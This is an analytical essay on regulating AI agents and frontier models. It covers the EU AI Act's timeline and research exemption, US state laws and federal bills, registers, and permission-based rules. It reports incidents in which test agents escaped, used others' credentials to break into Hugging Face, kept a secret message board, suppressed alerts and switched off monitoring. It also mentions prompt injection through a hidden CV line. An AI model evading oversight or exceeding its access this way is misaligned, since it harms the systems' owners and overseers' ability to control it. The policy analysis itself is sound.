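All of this guidance is voluntary for deployers. Existing law may hold the building-supplies firm responsible for a loss, but nobody will penalise it merely for letting its agent share the head clerk's login. Even so, the law firm Pillsbury observes that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors and government buyers ask for. This is more likely to affect a bank than a building-supplies firm.

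There is also little evidence on how many organisations follow the advice. IMDA's case studies come from organisations that chose to take part, several of which sell agents or security products. Dayos reports that its agent saved $121,000 a year in software licences, but the case study gives no error rate. Sixty companies commented on the framework, which shows interest but not how many have adopted it. To find out whether the advice works, a regulator would have to survey deployers or compare losses at firms that do and don't follow it.

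Small deployers may be unable to follow the official guidance even if they want to. The six agencies recommend about 60 practices for deploying and operating agents alone, from testing incident plans to requiring cryptographic proof before every privileged action. In its example of how to divide the work, IMDA assumes that an organisation has senior decision-makers, a product team, a cyber security team and users. At a firm with 40 employees, one person may do all of these jobs.

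Some of the advice requires more than current technology can do. IMDA acknowledges that current access systems handle agents poorly, particularly when one agent acts for several people or starts other agents. The six agencies say that small changes in wording and setting affect tests of agents so much that reliable validation is nearly impossible. That is a good reason for their caution about sensitive tasks, but it leaves a small firm with no dependable way to tell when its agent is ready for more responsibility.

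The most promising remedies shift work from small firms to suppliers or government, so that far fewer organisations would have to act. Suppliers could ship agents with separate identities and payment approvals already switched on, as Hayum and colleagues recommend. Siskind and colleagues want a national testing service for federal agencies that lack their own specialists, and a government could offer something similar to businesses.

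### Two tracks at the same time

The United States began work on agents while it was still reviewing models. CAISI was testing unreleased models when it launched the standards initiative. The NSA and CISA signed the five-country guidance about a month before the June executive order gave both agencies a role in reviewing models. In practice, therefore, work on agent deployment does not have to wait until work on model security is finished, at least when the deployment work consists of advice.

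Advice takes fewer staff than binding rules, though. The agencies could write one document for all deployers without inspecting any of them. Binding rules would need people to investigate complaints and check firms' records, and the American experience doesn't show that the government could staff both those jobs and the model reviews. The delay in the identity project might even be a sign of stretched resources, but the 600 responses or the difficulty of the problem could explain it just as well.

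## The EU AI Act, which regulated models before most uses

The official guidance on agents is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for both models and their uses. Duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, while most duties tied to risky uses will not apply until December 2027 or later.

### Duties on models and duties on uses

A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies build it into their products. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that puts a model or a system on the market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The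 law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

The Act's rules on uses depend on what an AI system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. A company that builds a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the system complies before selling it. Deployers have lighter duties. Most other systems are subject only to transparency rules or to no rules under the Act.

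The Act would not class the building-supplies firm's invoice agent as high-risk, even if the agent could empty the company's bank account, because paying bills is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list is based mainly on what a system is for and depends little on what the system has permission to do. A program that can only rank CVs is therefore high-risk.

### The dates and the delay

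The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; enforcement of the rules on models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
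| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Act's first bans on uses of AI took effect six months before its duties on models, but they cover only a short list of practices that few businesses would defend.

The two postponements come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties on hiring systems would otherwise have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Lawmakers had always planned to start with models, but the Omnibus lengthened the gap between the model duties and the hiring duties from 12 months to 28.

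### Why models came first

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, dealt with uses and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those duties during negotiations, after ChatGPT had made such models famous, and set them to apply before the high-risk duties. The Act's preamble justifies the earlier date by citing the rapid advance and spread of general-purpose models. This is a reason of principle, but it differs from the model-first argument that regulators should learn on a narrow task.

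The delay to the high-risk duties had more practical causes. The official text of the EU's Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A standard turns a general duty, such as adequate accuracy, into something a company can test. Without one, the maker of a hiring system has to guess how accurate it must be.

The European Commission originally proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers grant another delay.

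Political pressure probably mattered too. In an open letter in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on the duties for both models and high-risk systems. The Commission kept the start date for the model duties and later proposed delaying only the high-risk ones. The missing standards explain why it treated the two differently, which lobbying alone doesn't. Another possible reason is that the model rules fall mostly on a few American developers, while the high-risk rules affect many European businesses.

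This history gives the model-first view some support. Independent experts wrote the detailed guidance for model providers in less than a year, though they finished about two months late. The high-risk duties needed authorities in 27 countries and standards for many kinds of products, and neither was ready after two years.

The case is weaker evidence that work on models teaches regulators how to govern uses. The Omnibus mentions experience with the parts of the Act already in force, but the main problems it describes are delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities. The bodies that write the standards for high-risk systems and supervise most of those systems are separate from the regulators who deal with frontier developers, so a year of dealing with those developers did little to prepare them.

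Waiting also exempts some systems from the high-risk duties. Under the amended Article 111, those duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model. A hiring agent released in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties indefinitely if its design stayed the same. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

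Agents change often because their makers keep replacing the underlying model. The Omnibus leaves open whether a new model counts as a significant change in design. If it doesn't count, the delay will have made some early practices hard to change through legislation, as supporters of the deployment view fear.

### What the code of practice asks of developers

Developers can show that they meet the model duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act* quotes the Commission's confirmation that the code is adequate for this purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in another way.

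The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer has to state which attackers its defences should stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. This standard is close to level 3 on RAND's scale. The measures include encrypting the weights, limiting access to them and checking the backgrounds of staff who have access. The code also treats the model itself as a possible insider threat and suggests sandboxes to prevent it from copying out its own weights. Developers don't have to guard a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

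Developers must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Fortune (2026) reported the same four risks from a Commission statement in July. Developers must also consider how independently the model can act and which tools it might use, so the code covers some dangers of agents even though it applies to models.

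The code is much weaker on groups of agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, argue in Tech Policy Press that it acknowledges risks that emerge only when agents interact, but gives no guidance on reducing them. It doesn't even settle whether the model's provider is responsible. This omission is serious, given that cheating spread in Vaid's experiments and agents cooperated in the Hugging Face breach.

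### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not fine developers for breaking the model duties during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Next Web reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Barry Scannell, a member of the Irish AI Advisory Council, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its ultimate power is to impose fines. Article 93 does let the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model. But Scannell has a point, because a provider that refuses risks a fine, which doesn't remove the model from the internet.

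The Commission first used its powers by sending questions to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some developers received no questions because officials were already in close contact with them.

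Few people do this work. The Next Web counted 36 in the responsible unit in July, little more than one for each of the more than 30 companies to be questioned. Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office is to receive adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process, but it will also have more to supervise, including many agents built by the developer of the underlying model.

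### A hiring agent built on another firm's model

Suppose a recruitment-software company builds an agent on a large AI developer's model and sells it to the building-supplies firm. The agent reads CVs, ranks applicants, emails them and books interviews. The AI developer is the model's provider, the recruitment company is the AI system's provider, and the building-supplies firm is the deployer. If the building-supplies firm had built the agent for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer of the system. Netskope notes that attaching an agent to a model does not make a company the model's provider, although substantially modifying the model can.

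| Company | Main duties now | Main duties from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; reduce systemic risks if the model is powerful enough | Also agree in writing what information, technical access and help the recruitment company will get |
| Recruitment company | Make sure applicants know they are dealing with AI | Also manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, test accuracy and security, and show that the agent complies before selling it |
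| Building-supplies firm | Help staff who use the agent to understand it | Also follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the agent, keep logs and tell applicants about its use |

Some bans already apply. For example, neither the recruitment company nor the firm may use the agent to infer applicants' emotions from a video interview. Data protection and discrimination law also apply, so an applicant whom the agent rejects unfairly in 2026 may have a claim. But the AI Act does not yet require anyone to show that the agent is fit to rank people.

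The written agreement exists because the recruitment company can't inspect the model it builds on. CERRE (2025), a European think tank, explains that suppliers of open-source components don't need such an agreement unless they supply a general-purpose model. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) analyses how the Act divides duties, using principles such as who controls a risk and who can foresee it. By those principles, the recruitment company should be responsible for how the agent ranks people, because the AI developer doesn't know which jobs or applicants the agent will handle.

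Logs are harder to design for an agent than for a chatbot. AAIF, a foundation for agent technology, recommends recording what the agent requested, what happened and which version of the model was running. If a rejected job applicant complains, the firm can then see whether the agent ranked that person last or never opened the CV. Deployers must generally keep these logs for at least six months.

An agent that only booked interviews might not be high-risk, because the Act makes an exception for narrow procedural tasks. The recruitment company would have to document why the exception applied. The exception doesn't cover an agent that builds a profile of each applicant to rank them.

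The roles become less clear with general-purpose agents. Suppose the building-supplies firm buys an agent for email and scheduling, and a manager tells it to rank applicants too. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties, which a firm of 40 people could hardly meet.

The original provider would normally have to supply documents, technical access and other help, but the Act waives that obligation if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A single line in the contract could therefore leave the firm to meet a provider's duties without that help. The firm might not realise that it had become a provider, because changing the system's purpose takes only one instruction.

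Who builds the agent also determines who supervises it. A national authority would supervise the recruitment company's product. If the AI developer sold an identical agent built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, although national authorities would still supervise customers that use it. The AI Office can therefore examine a developer's model and agent together, but can't do this for the recruitment company's agent.

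### Whether the Act fits agents

The European Commission says the Act's existing definitions cover AI agents. In its answers to common questions, it says that agents that deal with people or generate content already face transparency rules, and that high-risk agents will face the later duties. It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether officials designate it as having systemic risk. The term "Agentic AI" appears only once in the Omnibus, under "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes for the bodies that check high-risk systems.

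The Future Society's 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve* broadly supported the view that the Act covers agents. In a talk about the report, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, one of its researchers said that both the model rules and the system rules apply to agents. The report concluded that good governance needs action from model providers, system providers and deployers. The current arrangement is incomplete by that standard, because most of the binding duties fall on the model provider until December 2027.

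Other work from the same organisation is more critical. Gardhouse and Oueslati write that the Act requires only model providers to address misuse, while agent providers have general cybersecurity duties. They also object that the attacks it names, such as corrupting training data or feeding a model deceptive inputs, were chosen with older kinds of AI in mind.

That second objection may be too strong. A CV with a hidden line telling the agent to rank its author first is a deceptive input, so a regulator could reasonably treat prompt injection as covered. The criticism of the robustness rules is more convincing, because those rules rely heavily on backup systems, which do little for an agent whose objectives gradually shift over weeks of work.

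The law firm Steptoe expects it to be hard to decide who is responsible when an agent causes harm, since developers, system providers, deployers and users may all have contributed. Mila's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* focuses on interactions between agents from different organisations. For example, a job applicant's agent might exchange messages with an employer's hiring agent. Each provider could test its own agent properly without anyone testing the two together.

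### The research exemption and the planned investigations

The rules on models also have a gap, which became obvious after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. According to MLex, the Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service. Lawyers who read this literally conclude that the Act did not cover the tests, however much damage they did.

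The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly because neither company planned such a trial, even though an attack on a working website has real-world effects.

The Commission instead told MLex that internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing it on the market, and that officials would decide case by case. The Act's preamble only partly supports this, because it generally excludes purely internal use unless that use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. The Commission's argument is harder to make for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. It is easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI had already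 begun to release.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, called the case-by-case approach insufficient for legal certainty. He thinks the law would need updating if the exemption proved that broad, because the danger begins once the technology exists, whether or not the public can use it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the existing Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. That is a sensible aim, but a court would still have to find support for it in the Act's text.

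Officials pursued the matter anyway. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, by Reuters' Foo, reported discussions with both companies on 31 July. The companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the office asked advanced developers about outside evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments that they can't break out of.

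On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The same day, Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Proceedings could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

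Bloomberg's sources also described a way around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks, and the code of practice extends that work to the period before release. Investigators could then examine how a company prepared a model for the market without having to show that the test itself was a market activity. This approach would work best for models that a company has released or plans to release. It would be much weaker for a model kept only for research, even if it were the company's most capable.

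## Laws and proposals aimed at the developer, the model or the agent's permissions

Three American states and the EU have imposed most of their legal duties on the companies that develop models. Other bills and proposals would regulate the agent, its permissions or the developer as an organisation. Each approach leaves out a different part of the risk, but a government may be able to combine them.

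### Three state laws with one template

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December but objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Amendments then brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three laws.

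The laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

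The states differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and checks. The Illinois entries below follow the state senate's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
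| Main addition | Yearly official advice on updating the definitions | Disclosure statement every two years | Independent audit every year from 2028; public list of developers |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming their main owners and contact people. Developers also share the cost of the office that supervises them. This partly addresses the worry that governments can't afford the staff for supervision, at least when it involves only a handful of rich companies.

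None of the three laws puts a duty on the building-supplies firm. They use "deploy" to mean giving someone else access to a model, so the AI company deploys the model when it sells the firm access. Connecting the model to the firm's own bank account doesn't count as deployment. Developers must publish a model's intended uses and any restrictions, but the laws don't require customers to follow them. The laws also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. That would probably exclude harm caused by faults in an agent's software, such as the one that dropped Summer Yue's instruction to wait before deleting emails.

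The laws cover internal deployment better. A large developer's plan must deal with the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

The duty to report incidents is much narrower. In the text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model, the developer might therefore have no duty to tell the state until someone was injured or killed.

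The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and public accounts don't suggest damage anywhere near $1 billion. OpenAI might still have had to report it under a provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. It is debatable whether a secret message board counts as deception. The provision better fits the behavior OpenAI later disclosed, in which agents inside the company suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring.

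### Models below the threshold

The 10^26 threshold misses many capable models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less computing than the threshold.

Lawmakers base the threshold on the number of calculations used in training because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but this number becomes a less reliable guide to a model's ability as algorithms improve. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 calculations to train a model this year, and better methods allow the developer to train an equally capable one next year with a third as many. The new model needs about 7 × 10^25 and falls below the threshold, though it is just as dangerous.

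A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer under the law, but its safety plan has to cover only the models above the threshold. A reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on LessWrong points out that Anthropic claims only that "most" of the Claude models it released in 2026 are below the threshold, so its strongest ones may still be above it. If so, the laws cover the models most likely to cause a catastrophe but leave out many of those that run ordinary agents.

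Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, went further, saying that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That claim needs more evidence, because McCandlish also acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, the figure the EU uses to presume systemic risk.

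California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions. Any change would then require the legislature to act.

### The bills in Congress

*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, summarises three of the federal bills. Lieu sponsors one of them, so the summary is an advocate's account. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, followed in September.

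| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Set national rules on documentation, risk management, audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make frontier companies maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous abilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days |
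| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence |

In August, Lieu's office wrote that no federal bill had yet produced real accountability. The Sanders–Casar ban had not become law by December, when Sanders was again calling for it in the Senate. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

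The incident reporting bill would close much of the gap in California's law by requiring developers to report a breach even if no one has been injured. The need for the kill switch bill is less certain. OpenAI's staff had a warning before the July break-in and let testing continue, so a faster way to stop the tests would not have helped. A shutdown would also stop every agent that depends on the model. The building-supplies firm might have to pay its invoices by hand for a week, so even a rule on developers can disrupt deployers' work. Developers also could not shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

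The Sanders–Casar ban depends on how intelligent a system is, which is hard to define in law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the bill would cover existing systems. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

Developers have also written proposals. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The principles Dario Amodei published a month later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) seem to go further. They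 call for government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

Going by these descriptions, the measures concern developers and their models. They would not limit what the building-supplies firm lets its agent do.

### Hadfield's registers for models and agents

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) argues that governments can't regulate what they can't see, and proposes one register for frontier models and another for agents.

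A developer would register a model by telling the government how much computing and data it had used, where the data came from, how it had tested the model, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. Officials would keep these details confidential, and the model would not have to pass any test. When Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed registration in 2023, they set the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They based it on the limit of governments' knowledge, not on a belief that danger began there.

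Business customers would help enforce the system, because a firm that bought access to an unregistered model could face a penalty, much like an employer who hires someone without checking their right to work. If officials found a serious danger, they could suspend the model's registration, and its customers would have to stop using it. Software might check the registration every time a customer's system called the model.

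The register of agents would give each agent a lasting public identity linked to a person or company, so that people could find out who is responsible for its actions. Suppose an agent orders 500 bags of cement in the building-supplies firm's name, and the firm denies sending the agent. The supplier could look up the agent and learn whom to sue, as people already do with companies. Hadfield thinks the law may eventually let some agents own property and be sued directly, which would make such a register essential.

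The most dangerous agents would never register, since a fraudster gains nothing by doing so. Hadfield proposes making anyone who deals with an agent check its registration, so that an unregistered agent would find few businesses to trade with. This works if the other business knows it is dealing with an agent. The building-supplies firm's agent originally signed in as the head clerk, so the firm's bank would have taken it for an ordinary employee. The check is also useless when nobody can make it. An agent that deletes its owner's emails has no trading partner, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's credentials. Registration would therefore help more with disputes between honest businesses than with attacks.

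Another reason the model register would not have covered the July break-in is that it applies to developers that want to offer a model in a country, and OpenAI never meant to release its research model. Hadfield leaves open whether businesses should have to check that a model is registered if they download it and run it only for themselves.

Hadfield has also worked with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, on a way for governments to regulate AI with fewer experts of their own. Officials would set a required outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed private companies would then compete to design the tests and check developers. A developer might choose the most lenient company, but Hadfield replies that such a company would risk losing its licence and all its customers. That threat is credible only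 if the government has enough skilled staff to recognise poor testing.

### Tsipursky's duties based on permissions

Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, argues in Common Dreams that the law should focus on what agents have the power to do. A program that summarises memos would face few requirements. An agent that can spend money, run code or change live systems would need limited credentials, human approval for high-impact actions, strict logs and a reliable way to stop it. He would also require companies to report serious incidents, and would have evaluators test agents in conditions close to real use.

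The main argument for this approach is that "authority is easier to observe" than intelligence. Whether a system can reach a protected database is a yes-or-no question, while developers and officials could argue for years about whether a model is superintelligent. The invoice agent would come under stricter rules on the day the firm connected it to the payment system, even though nobody had changed the model.

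However, permissions can change within hours. The firm might give its agent access to payments on Friday afternoon to clear a backlog, then withdraw it. An inspector who came on Monday would see a harmless agent. Agents can also combine their permissions. If one agent is allowed to read customer files and another to send emails, together they can leak the files, though neither could alone.

If an agent's permissions change on a schedule, a regulator could classify it by the most it is ever allowed to do and require a log of each change. An agent allowed to pay bills only on Fridays would then count as a payment agent all week. If agents pass work to each other, the regulator could classify the group by everything its members can do together.

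Rules based on an agent's permissions are harder to apply when the agent gains access that nobody granted. Tsipursky's main example is the Hugging Face breach, but the agents in that breach broke through the limits on their permissions. Tsipursky's rules would still have required isolation and logging because the agents could run code. A regulator would also need tests of the model's hacking ability to know how far to trust a list of permissions.

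An agent's owner can also observe its permissions much more easily than the government can. A regulator could visit five developers every month but could never visit every firm that has an agent. It could check a random sample of these firms, as tax authorities do, and investigate after losses. That would catch some careless firms and give others a reason to keep their records in order.

### Regulating the developer as an organisation

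In their 2025 paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company that develops frontier models. Coverage would depend on a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. The rules could then cover its security, internal deployment and handling of warnings, whichever models it was running.

A rule on the company avoids some difficult questions of definition. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the EU Act's focus on models has caused confusion about when a modified model becomes a new one. A rule on the company also wouldn't depend on whether a model had used slightly more or less than 10^26 calculations.

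The approach suits the July break-in well, because many of the failures, such as the dismissed alert, were organisational, and testing the finished model would not have revealed them. The state laws already take this approach to some extent, since they select companies partly by revenue. The Illinois auditors must also assess a developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out its safety plan.

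Evaluators who work inside the companies are another partial example. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

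Before this, METR depended more on what a company chose to send. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, and that Anthropic's own report relied substantially on non-public evidence. An evaluator working on site might also see things nobody thought to ask about, such as an alert that tired staff had dismissed.

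These arrangements, however, exist because the companies agreed to them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The evaluators can publish criticism but can't order a company to stop a test. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among the principles that Amodei wants in legislation. Such a law could make the arrangement compulsory.

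The main weakness of regulating large developers is that smaller ones are not covered. Winter and Bullock cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A threshold based on all of a company's research spending is harder to avoid than one based on a single training run. But a small company could still start from an open-weight model and cheaply add dangerous abilities. California's lawmakers conceded in SB 53 that smaller developers might someday pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

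### Winter and Bullock's case for building capacity first

Winter and Bullock make the most developed case for acting in sequence. They start from four assumptions:

- AI might bring changes as large as the industrial revolution within ten years;
- nobody knows what abilities or risks it will have by then;
- a technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight;
- the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

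They conclude that governments should hold off on heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to make good ones. Governments would hire experts, test models, collect confidential reports from developers, protect whistleblowers and help companies secure their model weights. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth the money if it had a 5% chance of improving how society handles such a change.

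They argue against early rules by pointing to governments' poor record of prediction. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Rules are also hard to change once a legislature has adopted them. Winter and Bullock therefore want a regulatory agency, not a statute, to define frontier models. They warned in April 2026 that simple computing thresholds would go out of date fairly quickly, and Kaplan's disclosure eight months later supports that warning.

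The first steps would require little work from developers. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule under which about five companies would each have emailed the government once every few months. Hiring experts is harder for the government, because AI companies can pay many times a government salary. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of private experts whom officials could call in during an emergency. They note that Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times what the United States gives CAISI, and they think even Britain's funding is far too low.

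One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that testing and information-gathering are hard to abuse, and they deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list. The events of June 2026 partly support them, because the Commerce Department withdrew Anthropic's models using export controls it already had. A lack of expertise didn't prevent drastic action, and better-informed officials might have found a narrower response.

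Shared logins and other early habits can become as hard to undo as early rules, which is a more serious problem for Winter and Bullock's argument. The argument is strongest where nobody yet knows what a good rule would be, as with models that help build their successors. It is much weaker when applied to giving each agent its own login, which the six security agencies already recommend.

Their proposed sequence also differs from the model-first view. They want governments to learn before imposing heavy rules, which doesn't require dealing with models before agents. Most of their practical suggestions concern frontier developers, however, and an agency that followed only those would still know little about how businesses use agents. Collecting reports of fraud and accidents involving agents would fit their argument just as well and be about as light a burden.

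OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar order for testing. Congress would first give CAISI permanent legal authority, money, specialist staff and secure computers. Once CAISI could do the work, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The plan dates from 2 June, before the Hugging Face breach, and its reporting duty covers only critical incidents involving deployed models. Read literally, this duty would not have covered the July test, although OpenAI also wanted outside experts to assess its internal deployments periodically.

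### Who would pay

Rules on models put most of the direct cost on a few developers, while rules on use spread it over many deployers. If five developers each spent $20 million a year on audits and better security, and passed the whole cost on to a million business customers, each customer would pay $100 a year. If the government instead made each of those customers set up separate logins, payment limits and logs, and this took 20 hours at $50 an hour, each would spend $1,000, for a total of $1 billion.

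The figures are invented, but they show why a business that uses agents might prefer rules for developers. They also omit the benefits of the spending. The extra $900 might stop a forged invoice from emptying the firm's account, which an audit of the AI company's safety plan would not do. If suppliers shipped these controls already switched on, each customer might need only an hour or two of work.

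The positions that companies take don't always match these costs. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to recent changes. OpenAI supports rules for developers but wants to avoid unnecessary barriers for companies that build on frontier models. Avoiding those barriers would protect startups and also OpenAI's own customers. A single federal law would save every large developer from dealing with several states.

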